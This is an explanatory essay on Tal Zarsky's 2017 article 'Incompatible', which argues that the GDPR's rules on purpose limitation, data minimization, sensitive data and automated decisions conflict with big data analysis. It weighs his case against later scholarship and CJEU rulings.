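# Tal Zarsky's "Incompatible: The GDPR in the Age of Big Data" (2017)

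## What does Zarsky's article claim, and what was it responding to?

Tal Zarsky's *Incompatible* (2017) is a law review article about how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, deals with big data analysis. Such analysis searches very large and varied datasets for patterns that nobody specified in advance, often to predict what people will do. Zarsky argues that the GDPR's versions of four central concepts in European data protection law each conflict with what big data analysis requires, and he calls for the law to change.

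Zarsky's article appeared in the *Seton Hall Law Review*, an American journal, in 2017 (volume 47, issue 4). He dated it 8 August 2017, after the EU had adopted the GDPR in 2016 but before the law began to apply on 25 May 2018. No regulator had yet fined anyone under it, so all his claims about its effects were predictions.

Zarsky is a law professor at the University of Haifa in Israel and is now dean of its law faculty. He wrote his doctorate at Columbia University on data mining, an older name for much the same activity as big data analysis. The University of Haifa's *Tal Zarsky* page lists his articles on the subject from 2002 onwards, many of them in American journals. He has also advised regulators, legislators and companies. He therefore came to the GDPR as a data mining scholar from outside the EU.

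### The GDPR and its four rules

In 1990 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed shared privacy rules because it feared that diverging national laws would hinder the common market. After five years of negotiation, these became the Data Protection Directive of 1995. A directive leaves each member state to write its own law to a common standard, whereas a regulation, such as the GDPR, applies directly across the EU. In *The European Union general data protection regulation*, Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) describe the GDPR as an extension and refinement of the Directive. Few companies had complied with the Directive, which they attribute to its paltry fines. In 2017 the French data protection authority fined Facebook €150,000, the most it could impose, for tracking people for advertising. Under the GDPR the maximum fine for the most serious breaches is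 €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company that turns over €50 billion a year could be fined up to €2 billion.

The GDPR defines personal data broadly, as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The core wording comes from the 1995 Directive, and the GDPR mainly lengthened the list of examples. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group in Washington that is critical of the GDPR, nonetheless complained that the new definition greatly widened the old one, pointing to location data and IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet (CEI, 2018).

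The data subject is the person the data are about, and the controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A controller needs a legal basis to process personal data. One basis is consent, and another is legitimate interests, which allows processing without consent unless the data subject's rights outweigh the controller's interest. Consent gives a company less freedom than an American lawyer might expect because, as Hoofnagle and colleagues stress, the GDPR's basic principles still apply after someone has agreed.

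Two of the four rules that Zarsky criticises are among those basic principles, in Article 5. Purpose limitation (he calls it "purpose specification") requires controllers to collect data for specified purposes and not to reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Data minimization limits controllers to the data necessary for those purposes. Article 9 allows them to process special categories of data, such as data on health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, only under listed exceptions. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. All four rules have forerunners in the 1995 Directive, so Zarsky is objecting mainly to lawmakers keeping an old framework after the technology had changed.

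### What big data analysis needs

Most definitions of big data describe the datasets. A common one, which CEI also uses, is high volume, variety and velocity (the speed at which data arrive). For the legal question, the method of analysis matters more than the size of the dataset. An analyst who already knows what she is looking for can say in advance which data she needs and why. Big data analysis is attractive largely because it doesn't require this knowledge. She can collect data widely, look for correlations, and find out afterwards what the data are useful for.

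Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from Google searches, is a good illustration. People with a fever searched for remedies or symptoms without meaning to contribute to epidemiology, and the value of their searches to that field became clear only when somebody compared them with official flu figures. Zarsky had used influenza prediction in 2015 as an example of a socially useful finding from personal data, and he footnoted a later report in *Nature* headed "When Google Got Flu Wrong". Including both the success and the failure is fair to the whole field, since a pattern that nobody predicted can also stop holding without warning.

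The difficulty is easy to see without much legal training, and Zarsky was not the first to see it. *Privacy by design in big data* (2015), a report for the EU's network and information security agency, concedes that reusing data goes against purpose limitation and that massive collection goes against data minimization. It still declines to call this a clash, arguing that there is "no big data without privacy" because big data will fail to meet people's needs if its users ignore privacy principles. That is a hope about how companies and customers will behave, and it resolves neither conflict.

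### The thesis and the pun

The title borrows a term from the GDPR. Under the regulation's purpose limitation principle, a new use of existing data must not be incompatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. A study for the European Parliament's science and technology panel, STOA (2020), paraphrases this negatively worded test as a demand that further processing be "non-incompatible", and lists it among the law's vague clauses and open standards. Zarsky applies the term to the law itself, writing that the GDPR's provisions are incompatible with the data environment that big data creates.

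He expects that either many of the provisions will quickly become irrelevant, or they will change data analysis for the worse, slowing innovation in Europe without necessarily giving Europeans more privacy. The article's short second part defines big data and connects it to EU law, the third discusses the four concepts in turn, and the fourth assesses their combined effects on regulated organisations, the EU and society.

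Zarsky writes that big data carries both hope and potential harm, and that the harm can reach people whose data the analysts never used. A lender, for instance, might find in its customers' data that some habit goes with missed payments, and then turn away an applicant with that habit who was never in the dataset. Zarsky proposes to change the law, both conceptually and practically, rather than reduce it.

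A year earlier, Mayer-Schönberger and Padova (2016) had read the GDPR differently in *Regime Change? Enabling Big Data through Europe's New Data Protection Regulation*. They agreed that the rules on collection had become tighter, but found a mixed picture on purpose limitation and on how long controllers may keep data.

### Where the argument came from

Zarsky had worked out much of the background two years earlier, while the GDPR was still a proposal. American companies and the US government were lobbying to soften it, often appealing to innovation. In *The Privacy–Innovation Conundrum*, Zarsky (2015) examined whether that argument was sound. He borrowed a distinction from Richard Stewart, a scholar of environmental law, between market innovation, which yields new products that firms can profit from, and social innovation, which benefits the public. Lobbyists tended to blur the two. Zarsky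 thought policymakers should have little sympathy for market innovation that brings no wider benefit.

Zarsky then went through five ways privacy might affect innovation and found fault with all four that favor privacy.

One argument that privacy promotes innovation is that privacy builds trust, trust brings people online, and their business pays for innovation. The European Commissioner Viviane Reding had used this argument to defend the planned reform. Zarsky replied that firms which profit from trust have enough reason to protect privacy without a law, and that people flock to services that offer little privacy. Another argument, which he took from the legal scholar Julie Cohen, is that people under constant surveillance conform, and people who conform don't invent things. He took this more seriously, because a single firm cannot shield its staff from surveillance by everyone else, but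 he thought it was too general to test or to guide policy.

The competition argument is that privacy law would shrink the stores of data that protect Google, Amazon and Facebook from rivals. Zarsky thought it could easily reduce competition instead, because a newcomer with no users may depend on buying data that a strict law would keep off the market. The last argument is that privacy law might create demand for privacy technology such as encryption. Zarsky accepted that it would, but doubted that the gain would match the innovation lost elsewhere.

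Zarsky took most seriously the claim that stricter privacy rules reduce innovation, partly because it dominated policy debate and partly because the mechanism is direct and the effect more or less measurable. He argued that the information economy depends on the flow of information, and that privacy law restricts this flow, much as scarce raw materials hold back a manufacturer. He considered paperwork a lesser cost, since asking for consent might take only a few extra buttons and menus. Purpose limitation was the possible exception, because a firm would have to either build costly systems to track each use of each person's data or give up on new uses altogether. Giving up new uses costs little to run, but the firm then cannot act on ideas it has after collecting the data.

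Zarsky singled out the argument that privacy rules should be loosened to encourage innovation, but then called it close to absurd. Online pornography and gambling have driven much innovation in payments, security and streaming, but a lobbyist who asked for looser rules on them for that reason would probably be "laughed out of the room". He questioned why privacy, which European law treats as a fundamental right, should be any easier to trade away. He also considered whether the problem might be legal uncertainty, but mostly rejected the idea because clear and strict rules would cure uncertainty as well as lax ones.

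He cautiously accepted that privacy law can be too broad. At its core it protects things people clearly want protected, such as information they don't want an insurer passing to their employer, but at the edges it may forbid practices that no good theory of privacy condemns. His examples were Google Street View, Amazon's recommendations and Facebook's habit of taking what users provide for one purpose, such as a profile page, and using it for others, such as suggesting friends or tailoring advertisements. All of these are hard to reconcile with the rules on consent or purpose, yet the public had embraced them. In such cases he leaned towards waiting to see what harm appeared, though he recognised that by the time the harm is clear the firm may be too rich and too popular to stop.

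The 2017 complaint rests on this argument, which infers what people find acceptable from what they use. Zarsky allowed that the inference fails where users did not properly understand what would happen to their data. But in a survey he cites, only 16% of respondents said they always read the privacy policies of the sites they gave personal information to. This is a weakness in the argument, because the exception could cover a great many of the cases he had in mind.

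In the last part of his 2015 article, Zarsky raised what he called an inconvenient truth for some European readers. The EU had strict privacy law and hardly any notable internet companies, while the United States had lenient law and Google, Facebook, Amazon, eBay, Twitter and Apple. He called this an anecdote resting on "merely two data points and many forms of interference", and went through the usual rival explanations: scarce venture capital, a European aversion to risk, the American clusters of universities and firms, and the head start of the first big companies. He added that some third factor might have produced both the strict laws and the weak industry.

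Zarsky saw reasons to doubt that the rival explanations covered everything. France had Minitel, a home terminal network, in the early 1980s, and Germany had StudiVZ, a social network that once turned down an offer from Facebook. Europeans had evidently found the money and taken the risks, and had even moved first. These cases weaken the rival explanations, but they add little to the case against privacy law. Minitel lost to the internet, and by Zarsky's own account StudiVZ lost because Facebook apparently had the better product. He suggested that comparing more countries, or watching what happened when one of them changed its law, would provide better evidence.

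In 2015 Zarsky also speculated that rules meant to protect Europeans from companies might have exposed them to a foreign government, which many would think worse. If strict law really had held back European internet companies, Europeans would have ended up using American ones, which moved their data to the United States, where the National Security Agency could intercept it. This possibility bears on the bleakest part of his later thesis, that the GDPR might deprive Europeans of innovation without giving them more privacy. He was less tentative in 2017, when he wrote that the GDPR's incompatibility with big data was "destined" to make many of its provisions irrelevant, or else would change big data analysis for the worse.

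## Do purpose limitation and data minimization rule out big data analysis?

Purpose limitation and data minimization both leave some room for new uses of data. Zarsky's claim that these principles are incompatible with big data analysis depends on how much room they leave.

### The legal tests

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires controllers to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from processing the data further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. *Purpose definition as a crucial step for determining the legal basis* describes compliance as a three-step process. The controller specifies each distinct purpose, works out whether any of its plans count as further processing, and then assesses any that do.

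The controller has to specify its purpose for collecting data before it starts. The Article 29 Working Party, through which European data protection authorities used to issue joint guidance, considered phrases such as "improving user experience" generally too vague. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, mention a 2014 Dutch order against Google in which the regulator objected that "the provision of the Google service" was not specific enough.

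A controller that wants to use the data for something new must usually weigh five factors, which Article 6(4) lists:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the controller and the data subjects
- the nature of the data, including whether they belong to a special category
- the possible consequences for the data subjects
- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymization (removing names and other direct identifiers, so that tracing a record to a person takes additional information)

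Article 6(4) doesn't say how to weigh its factors, so compatibility depends on the case. If the new purpose is compatible, the controller can rely on its existing legal basis; otherwise it needs the data subject's consent or a specific law. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project that published data protection guidelines for researchers, takes a stricter view of data collected with consent. It regards widening the purposes later as unfair, and therefore incompatible, because people consent to particular purposes.

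Controllers don't have to do this weighing when they reuse data for scientific research or statistics. Article 5(1)(b) treats these uses as compatible with the original purpose, provided the controller follows Article 89, which requires safeguards, including data minimization. Controllers may also keep data longer for these purposes.

Article 5(1)(c) requires data minimization, meaning that data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The 1995 Directive prohibited only "excessive" data, so Biega and Finck consider the new wording somewhat stricter. Hoofnagle and colleagues point out that, under the GDPR's preamble, controllers should process personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means.

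### A shop that mines its purchase records

Suppose an online shop records its customers' names, addresses and orders to deliver their goods. Two years later it starts a lending business. An analyst links the old orders to the first borrowers' repayment records and finds that certain combinations of purchases predict default. The shop then uses this pattern to decide who else may borrow.

Data minimization applies from the first order. The shop needs an address to deliver a parcel, but it doesn't need a date of birth. Biega and Finck discuss a website that asks for one to recommend products, and consider it irrelevant unless the recommendations involve astrology. The GDPR also limits how long the shop can store personal data. Once the goods have arrived, the period for returns has passed and tax law no longer requires the records, the shop has no reason to keep a list of who bought what.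 If it followed this rule strictly, the analyst might have no data left to mine.

Purpose limitation applies when the analyst begins her work. Predicting default is a new purpose, and most of the Article 6(4) factors count against it. Delivering a kettle has little to do with judging whether its buyer will repay a loan, and few customers would expect a shop to connect the two. The consequences could be serious, since a bad score may prevent someone from getting a loan. Pseudonymization would help while the analyst looks for patterns, but the shop must attach each score to a named person to use it. A court would probably find the new use incompatible, so the shop would need consent.

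Data minimization then applies again, this time to predicting default. The shop may use only the purchases it needs for the prediction, but the analyst can't tell which ones those are until she has examined them all. She might find that 20 of the 5,000 product categories carry nearly all the useful information. The shop could then ignore the other 4,980 for every later applicant.

The shop could have avoided part of the problem by saying at the outset that it would use orders to assess credit. Biega and Finck think that meeting the specification requirement largely takes "skilled legal drafting". A video service may not be able to rely on "improving user experience", but it could very likely rely on providing personalized video recommendations. It might even list purposes it has no current plan to pursue, which Biega and Finck describe as a trade-off between honesty and flexibility. The shop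 would still need a legal basis for the credit scoring, and delivering a kettle would not provide one. A more important limit for big data is that the shop can't list purposes nobody has thought of yet.

### Zarsky's objection, and the case for the rules

Zarsky argues that the GDPR's treatment of purpose limitation and data minimization is incompatible with the prospects of big data analysis. Biega and Finck quote him as writing that data minimization "relates to the scope and categories of data initially collected". The timing matters because an analyst can discard superfluous data later but often can't go back for data that nobody recorded. Zarsky had already argued in 2015 that purpose limitation forces firms to either track every use at great expense or give up new uses.

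Other writers have described the same difficulty, including some who don't share Zarsky's conclusion. The legal scholar Birnhack, in *A Process-based Approach to Informational Privacy*, traces it to the structure of data protection law, which follows data in a line from creation through collection and processing to deletion. Big data analysis takes data out of their original setting and mixes them with other data, so there is no single line to follow. Hoofnagle and colleagues observe that data minimization prohibits collecting personal data merely because they might be useful one day, and so in a way rejects many big data business models.

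Mayer-Schönberger and Padova give a more attractive example than the shop. Engineers at Duolingo, a language-learning app, looked through users' answers and noticed that Spanish speakers learning English made steady progress until one lesson, after which they often seemed confused. Moving the lesson later in the course significantly improved their results. The discovery seems to have harmed no one, and the engineers had not suspected the problem when they designed the data collection and had no hypothesis to test.

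Zarsky accepts that big data analysis can do harm, which is a good reason for having the rules. The shop's customers gave their addresses to receive parcels, and would have had no chance to object to the credit scoring if the shop could just start it. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* argues that the rules make controllers choose processing that is necessary for a stated purpose, rather than merely suitable for it. A user might freely agree to data processing that produces relevant recommendations, but most probably wouldn't agree if the recommendations mainly served an advertiser or a political party. Having to state the purpose exposes the difference. Biega and Finck add that surplus data create risks, from hacking to unreliable inferences. Zarsky could accept all these reasons for the rules and still call them incompatible with big data analysis, because the reasons don't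 show that the analysis can comply.

### Does the allowance for statistics let big data in?

Mayer-Schönberger, a professor at Oxford, and Padova, a former secretary general of the French data protection authority, thought EU lawmakers had provided a way to do big data analysis under the GDPR. Most big data analysis, and arguably all of it, is statistical. The GDPR doesn't define statistical purposes narrowly, so in their view the term covers the work of for-profit companies as well as public bodies. A company that collected its data lawfully could therefore reuse them for statistics without a new legal basis, and keep them for longer than usual. The GDPR also lets member states limit some individual rights for such uses, from which Mayer-Schönberger and Padova inferred that lawmakers had allowed them deliberately.

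Their own footnotes contain some evidence that lawmakers did not intend to be so generous. An earlier draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would have made statistics a separate legal ground for processing. The final text left this out, and Mayer-Schönberger and Padova take the deletion as a sign that lawmakers wanted a more conservative approach.

A larger obstacle is recital 162 in the GDPR's preamble. Processing counts as statistical only if its result is aggregate data rather than personal data, and if nobody uses the result or the underlying data to support measures or decisions about a particular person. The shop's loan decisions plainly fail this test. Mayer-Schönberger and Padova concede the point, and had earlier illustrated it under the 1995 Directive with a company that is losing customers. The company may use its records to predict what share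 of customers will leave, but not to predict which ones will leave and offer them special deals. Biega and Finck draw the same line under the GDPR. The shop could likewise estimate that 4% of its loans will fail and set money aside, but it could not use the model to turn down an applicant. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not operative provisions. Even so, Biega and Finck would be surprised if a court departed from this one.

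They suggest a possible way around it for some systems. A search engine might train a general ranking model on many people's data and then combine it with one user's data to personalize her results. The training might count as statistics even though the personalization doesn't. This reading seems too generous if the developer trains the model in order to personalize results, because recital 162 also rules out using the statistical result itself to support measures about individuals. Some recommendation systems also can't separate training from personalization, because they use each person's data both to train the model and to produce that person's recommendations.

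Biega and Finck also write at one point that such training would escape data minimization. That can't be quite right, since Article 89 includes minimization among the safeguards required for statistical processing.

The allowance still covers useful work. Estimating the spread of influenza would qualify, since the result is a count for a region, and the Working Party accepted some big data applications for market research. Duolingo's discovery would probably qualify too, because the engineers changed the course for a whole group of learners. But much of the commercial value of big data comes from treating individuals differently in advertising, lending and insurance, and the allowance does little to help companies do that.

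It also does not permit wider data collection. Mayer-Schönberger and Padova acknowledge that the GDPR remains traditional on this point, and they call the result a "peculiar kind of Big Data", with more reuse of data but great caution about collecting it. They also expected the rules to differ between countries, because each member state sets its own safeguards for statistics. Large established companies could afford to adapt to about two dozen sets of rules, and might lobby to shape those in their home country, whereas a startup selling across Europe would struggle.

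The research allowance looks broader. Quinn (2021), in *Research under the GDPR*, emphasizes that recital 159 includes privately funded research and technological development, and that a controller may reuse any personal data it lawfully holds for scientific research. This could favor technology and retail companies, which already hold large amounts of customer data, over universities, which have to negotiate for access. The shop's analyst might call her search for patterns research, but deciding whether to lend to someone is not research. It is also unclear whether the term covers in-house product development, as Biega and Finck note, and at companies such as Google the same people often do both.

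Anonymization might also avoid the problem, because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. *Privacy Issues and Data Protection in Big Data* (2018) recommends it as a simple way to comply, since the results of big data analysis are very often statistical findings with no direct link to individuals. But someone who combines an anonymized dataset with other sources can often identify people in it, and Mayer-Schönberger and Padova point out that full anonymization often means deleting most of the detail and keeping only sums and averages. The analyst needs that detail to match each customer's purchases to that customer's repayments.

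### How much data does the analysis need?

Biega, a computer scientist, and Finck, a law professor, question an assumption behind the dispute, that these systems need as much data as their owners collect. They cite Krause and Horvitz, who showed in 2008 that adding more information about each user improved personalized search by less and less. Researchers have since found similar diminishing returns in machine translation, speech and image recognition, and product recommendations. In simulations, Biega and other colleagues randomly shuffled search queries and product ratings in users' profiles, and found that personalization could still work well. Engineers already discard uninformative variables to improve their models, regardless of the GDPR. By default, Google automatically deletes new users' web activity after 3 or 18 months, which suggests that a large company can manage without much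 of its old data.

This evidence seriously weakens the claim that more data are always necessary, but it is weaker as a reply to Zarsky because even diminishing returns can be worth pursuing. If each doubling of the data cuts a model's errors by 7%, a company with a billion users may well want the next doubling, and measuring performance can't settle whether the law should regard that 7% as necessary. Biega and Finck themselves say that vast image datasets revived deep learning and that language systems gained from huge collections of web text. Their evidence also comes mostly from systems with a known task. A developer can measure how much data a search engine needs only after deciding what counts as a good search result, whereas Zarsky is concerned with analysts who don't yet know what they are looking for.

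Biega and Finck conclude that both principles remain feasible but difficult, and they attribute the difficulty more to four practical obstacles than to the quantity of data. The most basic obstacle is that engineers have no measurable definition of "necessary". How much data is necessary depends on the algorithm, so companies have an incentive to pick one that uses more data, because they can then claim to need it. A company could also assemble a large dataset in which every item seems to contribute, even though a much smaller one would have worked about as well.

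Removing a person's data from a trained model is also hard. If a customer withdraws consent, the company may have to train the model again without her data, which is expensive and harms the environment. Computer scientists have only recently begun to develop cheaper methods. Enforcement is also difficult because regulators can read a company's privacy policy but have great difficulty checking whether its systems follow it.

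The remaining obstacle is that data minimization can conflict with fairness, another principle in Article 5. Cutting data may barely affect average accuracy while making results much worse for particular people or groups. If only a few of the shop's borrowers are over 70, for instance, extra records might stop improving predictions overall but still improve them for older applicants. And if the shop deletes data on gender, it can't check whether its model treats women and men differently. Article 5 doesn't rank its principles. Biega and Finck propose reading "adequate" as sometimes requiring more data for fairness, and accepting that the extra data can then count as "necessary". This is sensible, but it somewhat weakens data minimization by giving controllers another argument for collecting more.

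Biega and Finck also partly support the other half of Zarsky's prediction, that many provisions would become irrelevant. If a competent lawyer can make almost any legitimate purpose specific enough, the duty to specify a purpose doesn't restrict much. They think the ban on incompatible reuse restricts more. For example, a company that collects an address for billing can't use it to tailor recommendations to the customer's location.

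### Two rulings from the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which gives binding interpretations of the GDPR, has since ruled on how strictly to apply both principles.

*Digi* (C-77/21), decided in October 2022, concerned a Hungarian internet and television provider. After a server fault in 2018, Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It didn't delete the copy when the work was finished, and in 2019 an ethical hacker accessed it and alerted the company. The Hungarian authority fined Digi, which challenged the decision. The Court held that purpose limitation does not forbid copying customer data into a test database if the new use is compatible under the Article 6(4) factors. It saw a link between fixing errors in the subscriber database and providing the service that customers had paid for, although it left the final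 assessment to the Hungarian court. But it held that a company may not keep such a copy longer than the tests and corrections require.

On reuse, *Digi* counts against a very strict reading of purpose limitation, since the Court accepted that a company may use its data in a way it had not announced. But this does little to help the shop's analyst, because the Court looked for a close connection between the old purpose and the new one, and repairing a database is far closer to serving existing customers than predicting who will default on a loan is. The part of the judgment on storage supports Zarsky's reading more, because big data analysts have good reason to keep old copies in case they turn out to be useful.

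*Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), decided in October 2024, supports him more clearly. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, objected to Facebook's use of his personal data for advertising, including data about his activity on other websites and apps. The Court held that data minimization prevents a social network from using all the personal data it has obtained, on and off its platform, for targeted advertising without a time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. Meta had already identified advertising as a purpose, so a company with no purpose in mind presumably has an even weaker case for keeping everything. Yet the Court did not ban targeted advertising or set a maximum size for a dataset. It required Meta to limit how long it uses data and which kinds it uses, and a company can meet those limits and still analyze a great deal of data.

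## Can the law single out sensitive data and automated decisions when machines infer so much?

Purpose limitation and data minimization apply to all personal data, but Article 9 sets stricter rules for certain kinds of data and Article 22 for certain kinds of decisions. These rules work only if a controller can tell which data and decisions they cover.

### What Article 9 forbids

Article 9 of the GDPR bars controllers from processing special categories of data unless an exception applies. These categories cover race, ethnicity, political opinions, religion, philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify a particular person. The list is closed, and Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) point out in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that it leaves out gender, age, financial situation and location, though people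 often suffer discrimination on these grounds.

The main exception for businesses is explicit consent, though member states may remove it. Other exceptions cover data that people have "manifestly made public", legal claims, employment law, medical care, public health, research and statistics, and substantial public interest. Several of these also need a basis in EU or national law. Legitimate interests is not among the exceptions, so a company can't process health data just because it has a good commercial reason. Hoofnagle and colleagues call the ban a "pain point" for businesses, because sensitive data are valuable for targeting advertisements.

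Explicit consent is less of an obstacle to collecting sensitive data than it used to be. Quinn and Malgieri (2022), in *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data*, recall that hospitals and researchers traditionally had to get a signature on paper, which made them hesitate to collect the data. Online, a pop-up box may be enough. But the GDPR added duties that continue after consent. A controller that processes special categories of data on a large scale must appoint a data protection officer and assess the risks in advance.

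Lawmakers singled out these data mainly to prevent discrimination. Quinn and Malgieri add a reason from human rights law. In *Z v Finland* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights stressed the need for suitable safeguards for health data. The two infer from this ruling that general rules for all personal data would not be enough.

### Health data in purchase records

Zarsky objects that big data analysis blurs the line between sensitive and ordinary data. Wachter's *Data protection in the age of Big Data* (2019) cites him for the point that "everything is potentially sensitive data, we just do not know it yet".

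The online shop that mined its purchase records to predict loan defaults could run into this problem unintentionally. If it sells glucose test strips, it could remove such products from the analysis, since an order for them immediately suggests diabetes. But the analyst might also find that customers who buy a certain sweetener, foot cream and wide shoes miss more payments. None of these products is obviously medical, yet many people who buy all three might have diabetes. The shop would then be turning away diabetic applicants without having recorded a diagnosis.

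Some companies draw such inferences on purpose. SCL's *GDPR Conundrums*, published by a British association of technology lawyers, mentions reports that the American data broker Acxiom can tell from people's purchases who is predisposed to diabetes. ITU's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency, warns that a health condition inferred from shopping could affect someone's eligibility for health insurance.

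Compliance is especially hard because the pattern may be discovered long after the sale. When the shop sold the foot cream, neither it nor the customer had any reason to treat the order as health data. If the order becomes health data once someone finds the pattern, the shop needs explicit consent from people who may have last visited its website two years ago. The shop could avoid this by treating every order as sensitive from the start, but then Article 9 would no longer distinguish sensitive data from other data.

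How serious the objection is depends partly on how much machines can infer. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) disputes the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything", which, if true, would severely challenge any law that distinguishes between types of data. Presumably no algorithm can infer diabetes from an order for one kettle. This is a fair correction to the more sweeping versions of the argument, but Zarsky's argument requires only that a good many ordinary records support sensitive inferences, and purchase records do. An inference can also do harm when it is wrong. If 60% of the customers with the suspicious pattern have diabetes, the other 40% may lose a loan over an illness they don't have.

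### Redefine the category, drop it, or regulate the inference

Quinn and Malgieri would keep the category of sensitive data but define it more carefully. Under a purpose-based definition, data are sensitive if the controller intends to draw sensitive conclusions from them, while under a context-based definition, they are sensitive if anyone could draw such conclusions, given the other data and the computing power available. They find that the GDPR mostly follows the context-based approach. Biometric data are the exception, because a photograph of a face counts only if someone processes it to identify the person.

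Quinn and Malgieri expect the context-based approach to cover more and more data as computers improve. Controllers would face extra work even when they had no interest in anyone's health, which might deter valuable research and commerce. They also fear "inflation", in which risk assessments become so common that companies treat them as a formality. Relying on purpose alone would be no better, because a company could deny that it intended to learn anything sensitive, or leave the data where someone else might exploit them.

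Quinn and Malgieri propose a two-step test. Data are sensitive if the controller intends to draw sensitive conclusions from them, now or later. Without that intent, they are still sensitive if they could reasonably be foreseen to reveal such facts in the context. The shop's orders for test strips would clearly count under the second step. The orders for foot cream probably wouldn't count until the analyst found the pattern, or until such patterns became common knowledge in the trade. The test spares the shop from investigating every remote possibility, but it doesn't remove the timing problem. Quinn and Malgieri admit that the hardest part is deciding how thoroughly a controller must investigate.

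Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, is closer to Zarsky. He calls singling out sensitive data "a dead end" because the categories are arbitrary, their borders are blurred, and companies can easily use ordinary data as proxies. If the law also protects data that support sensitive inferences, nearly all personal data may qualify as sensitive, and most organizations are already breaking the law on a vast scale. This is very close to Zarsky's prediction that many of the GDPR's provisions would become irrelevant.

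Solove would still restrict companies, with protection in proportion to the harm and risk of collecting, using and sharing data. A company could face strict rules if it used foot cream purchases to refuse loans, but hardly any if it used them to manage stock. This approach suits the shop example better than a list of categories does. However, someone has to judge the risk before the harm appears, and Zarsky had acknowledged in 2015 that by the time a harm is clear, the company may be too powerful to stop.

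Wachter and Mittelstadt, citing Zarsky, also accept that seemingly any data can become sensitive, but they draw nearly the opposite lesson. In their view, the GDPR gives people some control over the data used in an analysis but very little over its conclusions. They propose a "right to reasonable inferences", which would apply to inferences that invade privacy or damage reputation, and to predictions or opinions that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions.

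A controller would have to justify such inferences before using them at scale. The shop would have to explain why purchases are an acceptable basis for judging borrowers, why the prediction is relevant to a loan, and whether its data and methods are reliable. Applicants could then challenge an unreasonable inference. Germany had a narrower rule for credit scoring from 2010, since repealed, that required scientifically sound methods and relevant data and prohibited scores based only on someone's address.

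Wachter and Mittelstadt included the words "at scale" so that controllers could still explore data and develop new methods before having to justify anything. This matters for Zarsky's argument because their proposal would restrict what companies do with the results but leave room, at least under this rule, for the open-ended search he values. It would also give Europeans more protection than the GDPR does. Of the three proposals, it does the most to show that the law could accommodate big data analysis without giving up on privacy. Its weak point is the word "acceptable". Wachter and Mittelstadt don't want controllers to decide alone what it means, but people will disagree about whether buying habits are a fair basis for a loan, and statistics can't resolve that disagreement.

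### The Court of Justice on inferred data

When Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote, scholars disagreed about when ordinary data become sensitive. Some said the controller must intend to infer something sensitive from the data. One German commentator gave the example of a pizzeria that delivers to a drug treatment center. The pizzeria's records would not be health data unless it meant to learn about its customers' health. Other scholars said the data must be a reliable basis for the inference.

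Wachter, writing alone, reported that the Court had imposed both conditions, and considered both harmful to privacy. She relied on *Egan and Hackett* (T-190/10), a 2012 judgment which held that working as an assistant to a member of the European Parliament was not enough to reveal someone's political opinions. In her article with Mittelstadt, she read the same judgment as requiring reliability but leaving open whether intention was required. The judgment was not strong authority for a general rule, because it came from the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts.

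The Court of Justice (CJEU) took a much broader view in *OT* (C-184/20), decided in August 2022. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. The Court therefore held that publishing the name was processing of special category data. Article 9 refers to data "revealing" political opinions but "concerning" health and sexual orientation, and "concerning" could be read to require a more direct link. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court rejected that reading because it would treat some sensitive data differently from others.

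*OT* involved an easy deduction from a single name. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, July 2023) came closer to big data. The German competition authority had objected to Facebook combining its users' accounts with data on their visits to other websites and apps. The CJEU held that Article 9 applies if these data reveal sensitive information, regardless of whether the information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. It also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9's ban.

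*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a commentary on the case, describes the Court's treatment of the GDPR as mostly a helpful restatement of existing law. That understates the importance of the passage on Article 9, where the Court rejected both conditions that Wachter had attributed to it, making her earlier view on this point out of date. The broader complaint she and Mittelstadt made still stands, because the ruling decides when a company may process sensitive data but doesn't require the company's inferences to be reasonable.

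A third judgment, *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23) of October 2024, is directly relevant to the shop. The Court held that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even when no prescription is needed and the customer might be buying for someone else. Orders for foot cream are less closely linked to health, and the Court has not said how weak a correlation can be before data no longer count as "revealing" sensitive information.

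These rulings strengthen Zarsky's objection in one way. The shop can't escape Article 9 by saying it was only trying to predict defaults, so more of its ordinary records may need explicit consent. But the Court kept the category despite the blurred line, and extended the stricter rules to more data. Quinn and Malgieri feared that this would devalue those rules.

### Automated decisions under Article 22

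Article 22 is worded as a right and covers only "solely" automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. PANELFIT's *Right not to be Subject to Automated Decision-Making* lists contract termination and the denial of a social benefit or citizenship as examples of legal effects.

The word "solely" leaves a large gap. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, companies may still use systems that only prepare a human decision or recommend one. The Article 29 Working Party tried to narrow the gap by requiring the human to have the authority and competence to change the result. An employee who approves whatever the computer suggests doesn't count as human involvement.

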